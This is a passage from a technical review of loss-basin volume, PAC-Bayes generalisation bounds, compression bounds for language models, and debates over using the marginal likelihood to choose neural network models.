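They trained networks on different amounts of data, from 60 to 60,000 images for MNIST, then measured all their basins using the training loss on the same small set. Each measurement used 500 directions and usually a loss cutoff of 0.1. To limit the effects of rescaling, they scaled the perturbation of each layer or convolutional filter by the size of its weights.

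On the 60-image loss surface, every network had almost zero loss. The networks trained on only those 60 images had the largest basins and a test accuracy of about 67%, while those trained on all 60,000 had much smaller basins and an accuracy of about 98%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average and shortest radii were also larger for the networks trained on less data, so the longest radius alone doesn't explain the difference in basin size.

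This refutes the claim that, among networks that fit a given training set, those in larger basins generalise better, but not the claim that training tends to find large basins. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on a given set had larger basins on that set's loss surface than any of the networks trained on more data. The solutions that generalise better already existed on the loss surface for the 60-image training set, but their basins were too small for training to find.

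More data changes which solutions still fit. Suppose that two groups of functions fit the first 60 examples. Rough rules have a prior mass of 10^−20 and an error of 30%, and good rules have a prior mass of 10^−30 and an error of 2%. A posterior draw is 10 billion times as likely to be a rough rule as a good one. Each new example eliminates, on average, 30% of the remaining mass of rough rules and 2% of the remaining mass of good ones. After about 70 more examples, the good rules have more mass than the rough ones, although both masses have shrunk.

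Fan and colleagues saw the same process in basins. When they added examples that a network had not trained on, its loss soon exceeded the cutoff and its basin disappeared. Among the networks that still fit, those trained on the larger set had the largest basins. Comparing the size of a basin measured on 60 images with one measured on 60,000 therefore doesn't show which network will generalise better. Even on a fixed set, volume is a better guide to which solution training will find than to how good that solution is.

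In their poisoning experiments, poisoned examples equal to about 3% of the training set were enough to make basins noticeably smaller, and wrongly labelled examples shrank them much more than the same number of correctly labelled ones. Simplicity bias would explain this, because a rule that already fits the data can predict many of the correct labels, but each wrong one needs a separate exception.

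### A power law in the amount of data

Fan and colleagues also measured each network's basin on the loss surface of its own training set. For image classification, the longest radius followed

r_max ∝ D^α,

where D is the number of training examples. The third column gives the radius that this formula predicts after a thousandfold increase in data, as a share of the original. MLP and CNN are fully connected and convolutional networks.

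| Network and data | α | Radius after 1,000 times more data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data | Test accuracy, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | −0.184 | 28% | 67.5% | 97.7% |
| MLP with SAM, MNIST | −0.149 | 36% | 67.8% | 97.8% |
| CNN, MNIST | −0.085 | 55% | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | −0.339 | 10% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | −0.234 | 20% | 23.0% | 75.5% |

For the first network, which has about 235,000 parameters, the volume falls by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude while test accuracy rises by 30 percentage points.

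On each data set, the networks that generalised better also had basins that shrank more slowly. Fan and colleagues suggest that when a network generalises well, the loss on a small training set is already close to the loss on all possible data, so new examples change the loss surface less. But α depends heavily on how it is measured. For the first network, it was −0.265 with a loss cutoff of 0.01, and −0.086 when the perturbations were not scaled. Removing the scaling changed α by as much as the difference between the MLP and the CNN.

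Basins did not always shrink. When Fan and colleagues trained a network on an unbalanced set of classes, its basin was larger on that set than on a smaller, balanced one. This is possible because they measured the average loss, which falls if the network handles the added examples well.

With the amount of data fixed, flatter solutions did somewhat better. SAM and small batches both produced larger basins and higher test accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, the relation was noisy and varied with the task. The correlation between volume and accuracy can therefore be positive when networks differ in their optimiser and negative when they differ in the amount of training data.

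### When training misses the largest basin

The pattern did not hold for the swiss roll task, in which a network separates interlocking spirals of points, or for arithmetic modulo 97. With enough training data, training on these tasks sometimes found networks with smaller basins than networks trained on more data. If training simply led to the largest basin, it should have found the networks with larger basins instead.

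Fan and colleagues reply that the total volume of similar solutions matters, not the size of any one basin. For example, a thousand basins of volume 1 make a better target than one basin of volume 100. They also note that the differences were small compared with those in image classification and similar to the variation between random seeds. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the volume account harder to test because the radial method measures one basin and cannot count the others.

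Fan and colleagues measured basin volume during grokking, in a network trained on about a third of their modular arithmetic data set. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically and the volume of the basin shrank steadily. The network therefore moved to a smaller basin that generalised better.

Measurements of total volume give the opposite result. According to *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026), *Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?* (2025) applied the same kind of method as Yang and colleagues to grokking and found that the generalising solutions together filled a much larger space than the memorising ones. The two kinds of measurement can both be correct if generalising solutions have small basins but are very numerous. However, ordinary training stayed among the memorising solutions for a long time, which shows that training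 does not immediately go where most of the volume is.

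## Marginal likelihood as an error bound and as a way to choose models

Measuring one basin leaves out all the other parameter settings that fit the training data. The evidence P(S), or marginal likelihood, includes them all, and a PAC-Bayes bound turns it into a guarantee on test error. Researchers disagree about whether the evidence can also be used to tell which of several models will predict best.

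### From divergence to evidence

PAC-Bayes bounds concern a randomised classifier, which draws a function from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Let P be a prior fixed before anyone sees the data, ê the average training error of functions drawn from Q, and e their average test error. In the version used by Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, with probability at least 1 − δ over the m training examples, every Q satisfies

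ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (m − 1).

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are. KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, which is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions f drawn from Q. Under this bound, Q can do much worse on new data than on the training data only if it is far from the prior.

Now let Q be the Bayesian posterior over functions that fit S without error. Each of these functions has Q(f) = P(f)/P(S), so the ratio Q(f)/P(f) is always 1/P(S), and the divergence is −ln P(S). The training error is zero, so the left side becomes −ln(1 − e).

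Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version for single draws from this posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and at least 1 − γ over the draw of f, the test error ε of f satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) < (ln 1/P(S) + ln m + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ) / (m − 1).

Most of this formula follows from a short calculation. As in the weighted Occam bound, the functions with error above ε that fit all m examples have a total prior mass of at most (1 − ε)^m on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, their mass is at most (1 − ε)^m/δ, so their share of the posterior is at most (1 − ε)^m/(δP(S)). This bound falls to γ when −ln(1 − ε) reaches (ln 1/P(S) + ln 1/δ + ln 1/γ)/m. The full theorem has an extra ln m, and m − 1 instead of m, because the error level depends on P(S), which is unknown until the data are seen.

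For example, suppose a network has ln 1/P(S) = 1,000 on 10,000 images from two classes, and δ and γ are both 0.05. The numerator is 1,000 + 9.2 + 3.0 + 3.0, or about 1,015. Dividing by 9,999 gives 0.1015, so the test error is below 1 − e^(−0.1015), or 9.7%. If the labels are random, ln 1/P(S) is at least 10,000 × ln 2 on average, or about 6,931. The bound is then 50%, the same error rate as guessing.

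Working with functions instead of parameters also makes the bound tighter. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved that the divergence between two distributions over parameters is at least as large as the divergence between the distributions over functions they produce. For instance, if a network's units can be ordered in (40!)² equivalent ways, concentrating the parameter distribution on one ordering instead of spreading it evenly over all of them raises its divergence by about 221, although the distribution over functions stays the same.

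### Evidence as an average over the learning curve

Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image data sets reduced to two classes. They estimated P(S) by treating the networks as infinitely wide.

The bound followed the difficulty of the data well. With 10,000 training images, it rose along with the test error as the share of corrupted labels increased, and its values put CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and MNIST in the correct order of difficulty. As the training-set size m grew, both the bound and the test error fell roughly as a power of m, with similar exponents that depended mostly on the data set and only slightly on the architecture.

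The bound's results for architecture were good but less decisive. Among variants of ResNet, DenseNet and other modern networks trained on 15,000 images, those with a lower value of the bound clearly tended to have lower test error on each data set. The bound also correctly predicted that a convolutional network would do best with average pooling, worse with max-pooling and worst with no pooling. But the differences between modern architectures were small, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether mismatches between the bound and the test error came from the theory or from their approximations.

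The evidence P(S) tracks test error because −ln P(S) is the total loss, over the whole learning curve, of a Bayesian learner that predicts each label before seeing it. This follows from the chain rule, which writes P(S) as the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Once the learner rarely makes mistakes, each term in the total is close to its error rate at that point. If the error falls in proportion to m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the average over the curve is about 1/(1 − α) times the final error. With α = 0.5, the bound is about twice the true error for large m. This constant holds only if the learner's error probability doesn't vary too much between test examples.

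The infinite-width estimate of P(S) cannot show the effect of width, and the bound does not account for the optimiser. The computation grows with the cube of the number of images, so using more than about 100,000 is difficult. The theorem is about draws from the posterior, so applying it to SGD relies on the evidence that SGD behaves similarly.

### Noise tolerance and distance from the prior

Dziugaite and Roy's approach avoids estimating P(S). They obtained the first explicit bounds below 1 for trained networks with far more parameters than examples. They trained the networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using 55,000 MNIST images.

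They began with weights found by SGD and built a network that adds Gaussian noise to those weights for every prediction. Their prior was Gaussian, with variance λ around the random starting weights w₀. They could centre it there because w₀ does not depend on the data. After training, they chose λ from a list fixed in advance, and they divided the bound's allowed probability of failure among the values on that list.

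If every one of d weights has the same noise variance s, the divergence is

KL = (d/2)(s/λ − 1 − ln(s/λ)) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(2λ).

The part with s is zero when the noise is as wide as the prior, and grows as the noise gets narrower. A sharp minimum makes this part large because its weights tolerate only narrow noise. The other part grows with the distance between the weights and their starting values w₀, relative to the width of the prior. A flat minimum therefore gets a good guarantee only if it is also close to w₀.

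The noise has to be wide. If s were a hundredth of λ, each weight would add 1.8 to the divergence, and 471,000 weights would add about 850,000, far too much for 55,000 examples. Dziugaite and Roy gave each weight its own noise variance and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimise the bound. The table gives error rates and bounds in per cent. Each bound below 100% holds with probability 96.5%.

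| Hidden layers and labels | Parameters | Test error, SGD | Test error, noisy network | Bound | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units, true labels | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 5,144 |
| One of 1,200 units, true labels | 943,000 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 17.9 | 5,977 |
| Two of 1,200 units, true labels | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 22.3 | 8,558 |
| One of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 135.2 | 201,131 |

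A divergence of 5,144 is only 0.011 per weight in the smallest network. Even if the weights had not moved from w₀, the noise variance would have to average at least 80% of the prior variance. The training data therefore determine very little about most individual weights.

These bounds distinguish true labels from random ones, but they are several times the actual error. They also rank the networks incorrectly. Of the three networks trained on true labels, the largest has the lowest SGD test error but the highest bound. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that symmetries may explain this, because larger networks have more equivalent arrangements of weights and the method uses only one. The guarantee also applies to the noisy network, not the original one.

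Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, which adds the average rise in loss under noise to a term that grows with the size of the weights. The bound tracked the difficulty of the data and the number of training examples, but not the degree of overparameterisation.

### Shorter codes for language models

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes a line of work that bases the prior on code length instead of using a Gaussian. In 2022, Lotfi and others used the universal prior, which gives less mass to models with higher Kolmogorov complexity. The size of a model's compressed file puts an upper limit on that complexity. To get small files, they trained networks within a small subspace of the possible weights and then rounded the result.

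In 2024, Lotfi and others extended this to language models with a method called SubLoRA. LoRA restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, and SubLoRA further restricts those matrices to a small subspace. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), SubLoRA gave the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Those bounds treated each document as an example. A later paper instead treated each token (a word or part of one) as an example, using an inequality that allows tokens to depend on earlier ones.

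The best bounds before 2026 used trained weights rounded to about 4 bits each. This again gives every setting equal prior mass, so the code length is proportional to the parameter count. A common rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the code length is 0.2 bits per token for a model of any size, so the bound can improve with scale only through other terms, such as the variability of the loss.

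Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a code whose length does not depend on the parameter count. It describes how to train a "student" model, using a "teacher" model that normally learns from real data. At each step:

1. The student generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using random numbers that anyone with the seed can reproduce.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
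3. The code records the number of that candidate, and the student trains on it.

Someone with the code, the seed and the student's starting weights can repeat the training without the teacher. Each step adds roughly KL(teacher‖student) bits to the code, so it adds almost none when the two models already agree. A code that records the real training text also has to encode all of that text's unpredictable details.

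For language models trained with efficient use of compute, the new code takes about 1 bit per parameter. Qiu and colleagues used it to get the tightest bounds so far for models with billions of parameters. These bounds are tighter than those for 4-bit rounding, even assuming that rounding does no harm, and they improve with scale. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones compressed to much smaller sizes. This is strong evidence against using parameter counts to explain generalisation, but it doesn't directly measure volume in parameter space. The prior favours models that a particular training procedure can reach with little guidance, so it reflects the optimiser as well as the architecture.

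The guarantee applies only to the student, an approximate copy of the teacher. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other compression bounds have the same limitation.

The choice of prior also affects the bound for prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform prior over 50-token prompts gives ln 1/P(f) = 576 for each prompt, so the weighted Occam bound is vacuous with 500 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative priors to get non-vacuous bounds from small data sets.

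### Good priors and good predictions

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes the main objection to choosing models by their evidence. Evidence measures how well the prior predicts the training data, but someone choosing a model wants to know how well the posterior, conditioned on those data, will predict new data.

Their simplest example shows the difference. Each observation is normal with an unknown mean u and variance 1, and the prior on u is also normal. Suppose 20 observations average 1. The table compares three priors.

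| Prior on u | Evidence, relative to the top row | Predicted mean of the next observation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1,000 | 1/606 | 1.00 |
| Mean 2, standard deviation 0.26 | 1/14 | 1.42 |

Making the prior a thousand times as wide divides the evidence by 606 but barely changes the prediction. If the first observation is 1, that observation alone causes nearly all of the drop in evidence. The wide prior makes that value very improbable, but after one observation the posterior is already in the right place. The narrow prior in the bottom row has about 45 times the evidence of the wide one, yet its prediction is far worse.

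A more realistic example uses sums of sine and cosine waves. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a function with nine frequencies, then fitted one model with nine frequencies and another with three. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but the smaller one had a log evidence of 53.8 against 28.9, so its evidence was about 65 billion times higher. The larger model predicted better after about 50 points, but its evidence did not exceed the smaller model's until 297 points.

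They also compared 25 convolutional networks and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the Laplace approximation to the evidence. The evidence correlated positively with test accuracy under a narrow prior on the weights but negatively under wider priors, even though the width of the prior hardly affected accuracy. The correlation became positive again when they fitted a separate prior width for each layer, but it stayed negative among the convolutional networks when they fitted a single width for the whole network.

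Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which omits the early terms of the chain rule:

ln P(examples m to n | examples 1 to m − 1).

It measures how well the model predicts the later examples after learning from the earlier ones. It favoured the nine-frequency model, and in the network comparisons it correlated positively with test accuracy at every prior width. Those comparisons used 80% of the training data for training, 5% to adjust the posterior and the remaining 15% to compute the measure.

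### Replies to the objection

Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that log evidence is equivalent to a form of cross-validation that averages the score for predicting held-out examples over every possible held-out set of every size. Evidence therefore measures prediction, but it gives as much weight to predictions made from very few examples as to those made from nearly all of them. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that Occam's razor and Bayesian model selection are ambiguous about what to optimise when there are several data points.

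*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, questions how well the conditional measure works in deep learning. In Lotfi and colleagues' own tests, the ordinary validation loss of the averaged Bayesian predictions correlated with test accuracy about as well as the conditional measure did. They reply that the measure can be more practical than cross-validation for tuning many settings at once. It did improve the tuning of models that combine neural networks with Gaussian processes, especially on small data sets. But, like test error, it does little to explain why a network generalises.

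Some of the failures with neural networks may come from the Laplace approximation. The scale of the weights doesn't affect the labels that a ReLU network without biases predicts, so the zero-error evidence P(S) is the same for any prior width, whereas the Laplace estimate depends heavily on that width. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that the approximation covers only one of many minima, but still calls evidence a reasonable way to select models. The approximation can't explain the failures in the Gaussian and sine-wave examples, where Lotfi and colleagues calculated the evidence exactly.

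A better prior does help with the sine waves. The true function had smaller coefficients at higher frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the nine-frequency model a prior with the same pattern, its evidence became comparable to the smaller model's, and it predicted well from both small and large samples. The original prior described the function poorly, and the low evidence correctly reflected that. But people usually compare models because they don't know which prior is good.

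Researchers still use evidence to choose architectures. *Evidence-Guided Neural Architecture Selection under Uncertainty for Subject-Specific Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2026) scores networks by Laplace evidence. It averages over the prior's width and the noise level instead of fixing them, which partly addresses the sensitivity to the prior. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) derives an approximate formula for how evidence changes with the product of depth and training-set size, divided by width. The formula can show when greater depth makes the data more probable under the prior, but a deeper network with higher evidence does not necessarily predict better after training.

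### Bounds, data sets and architectures

Evidence is best justified as an error bound for one model chosen in advance. High evidence then guarantees that most of the posterior generalises well, but low evidence gives no guarantee either way, as the wide Gaussian prior shows. For real networks, however, the values of P(S) are approximations with no guaranteed accuracy. A noise or compression bound is better for anyone who needs a certified number, although it applies to an altered version of the network.

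Comparing data sets with a fixed architecture is also fairly reliable. The prior is the same throughout, so a difference in evidence must come from the data. Valle-Pérez and Louis ranked the data sets correctly for sufficiently large training sets, as did Zhang and Louis in a later test.

Evidence is useful for ranking architectures only as a first guess to check against held-out data, because the prior changes with the architecture. The shape of the learning curves probably explains the conflicting results. If one model predicts better at every training-set size, it also has the higher evidence. Valle-Pérez and Louis found similar exponents for most architectures on a given data set, so the curves had little tendency to cross. The curves for the two sine-wave models did cross, and because the smaller model predicted better at first, its evidence stayed higher long after its predictions had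 become worse than the larger model's.

Tuning the prior to maximise evidence is riskier still. Comparing k fixed models adds only ln k to the numerator of the bound, or about 3.2 for 25 architectures. Continuous tuning searches infinitely many priors, so this correction no longer gives a guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues showed the risk with a Gaussian process whose average prediction came from a small neural network. When they trained the network to maximise the evidence, the model fitted the training points closely but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.
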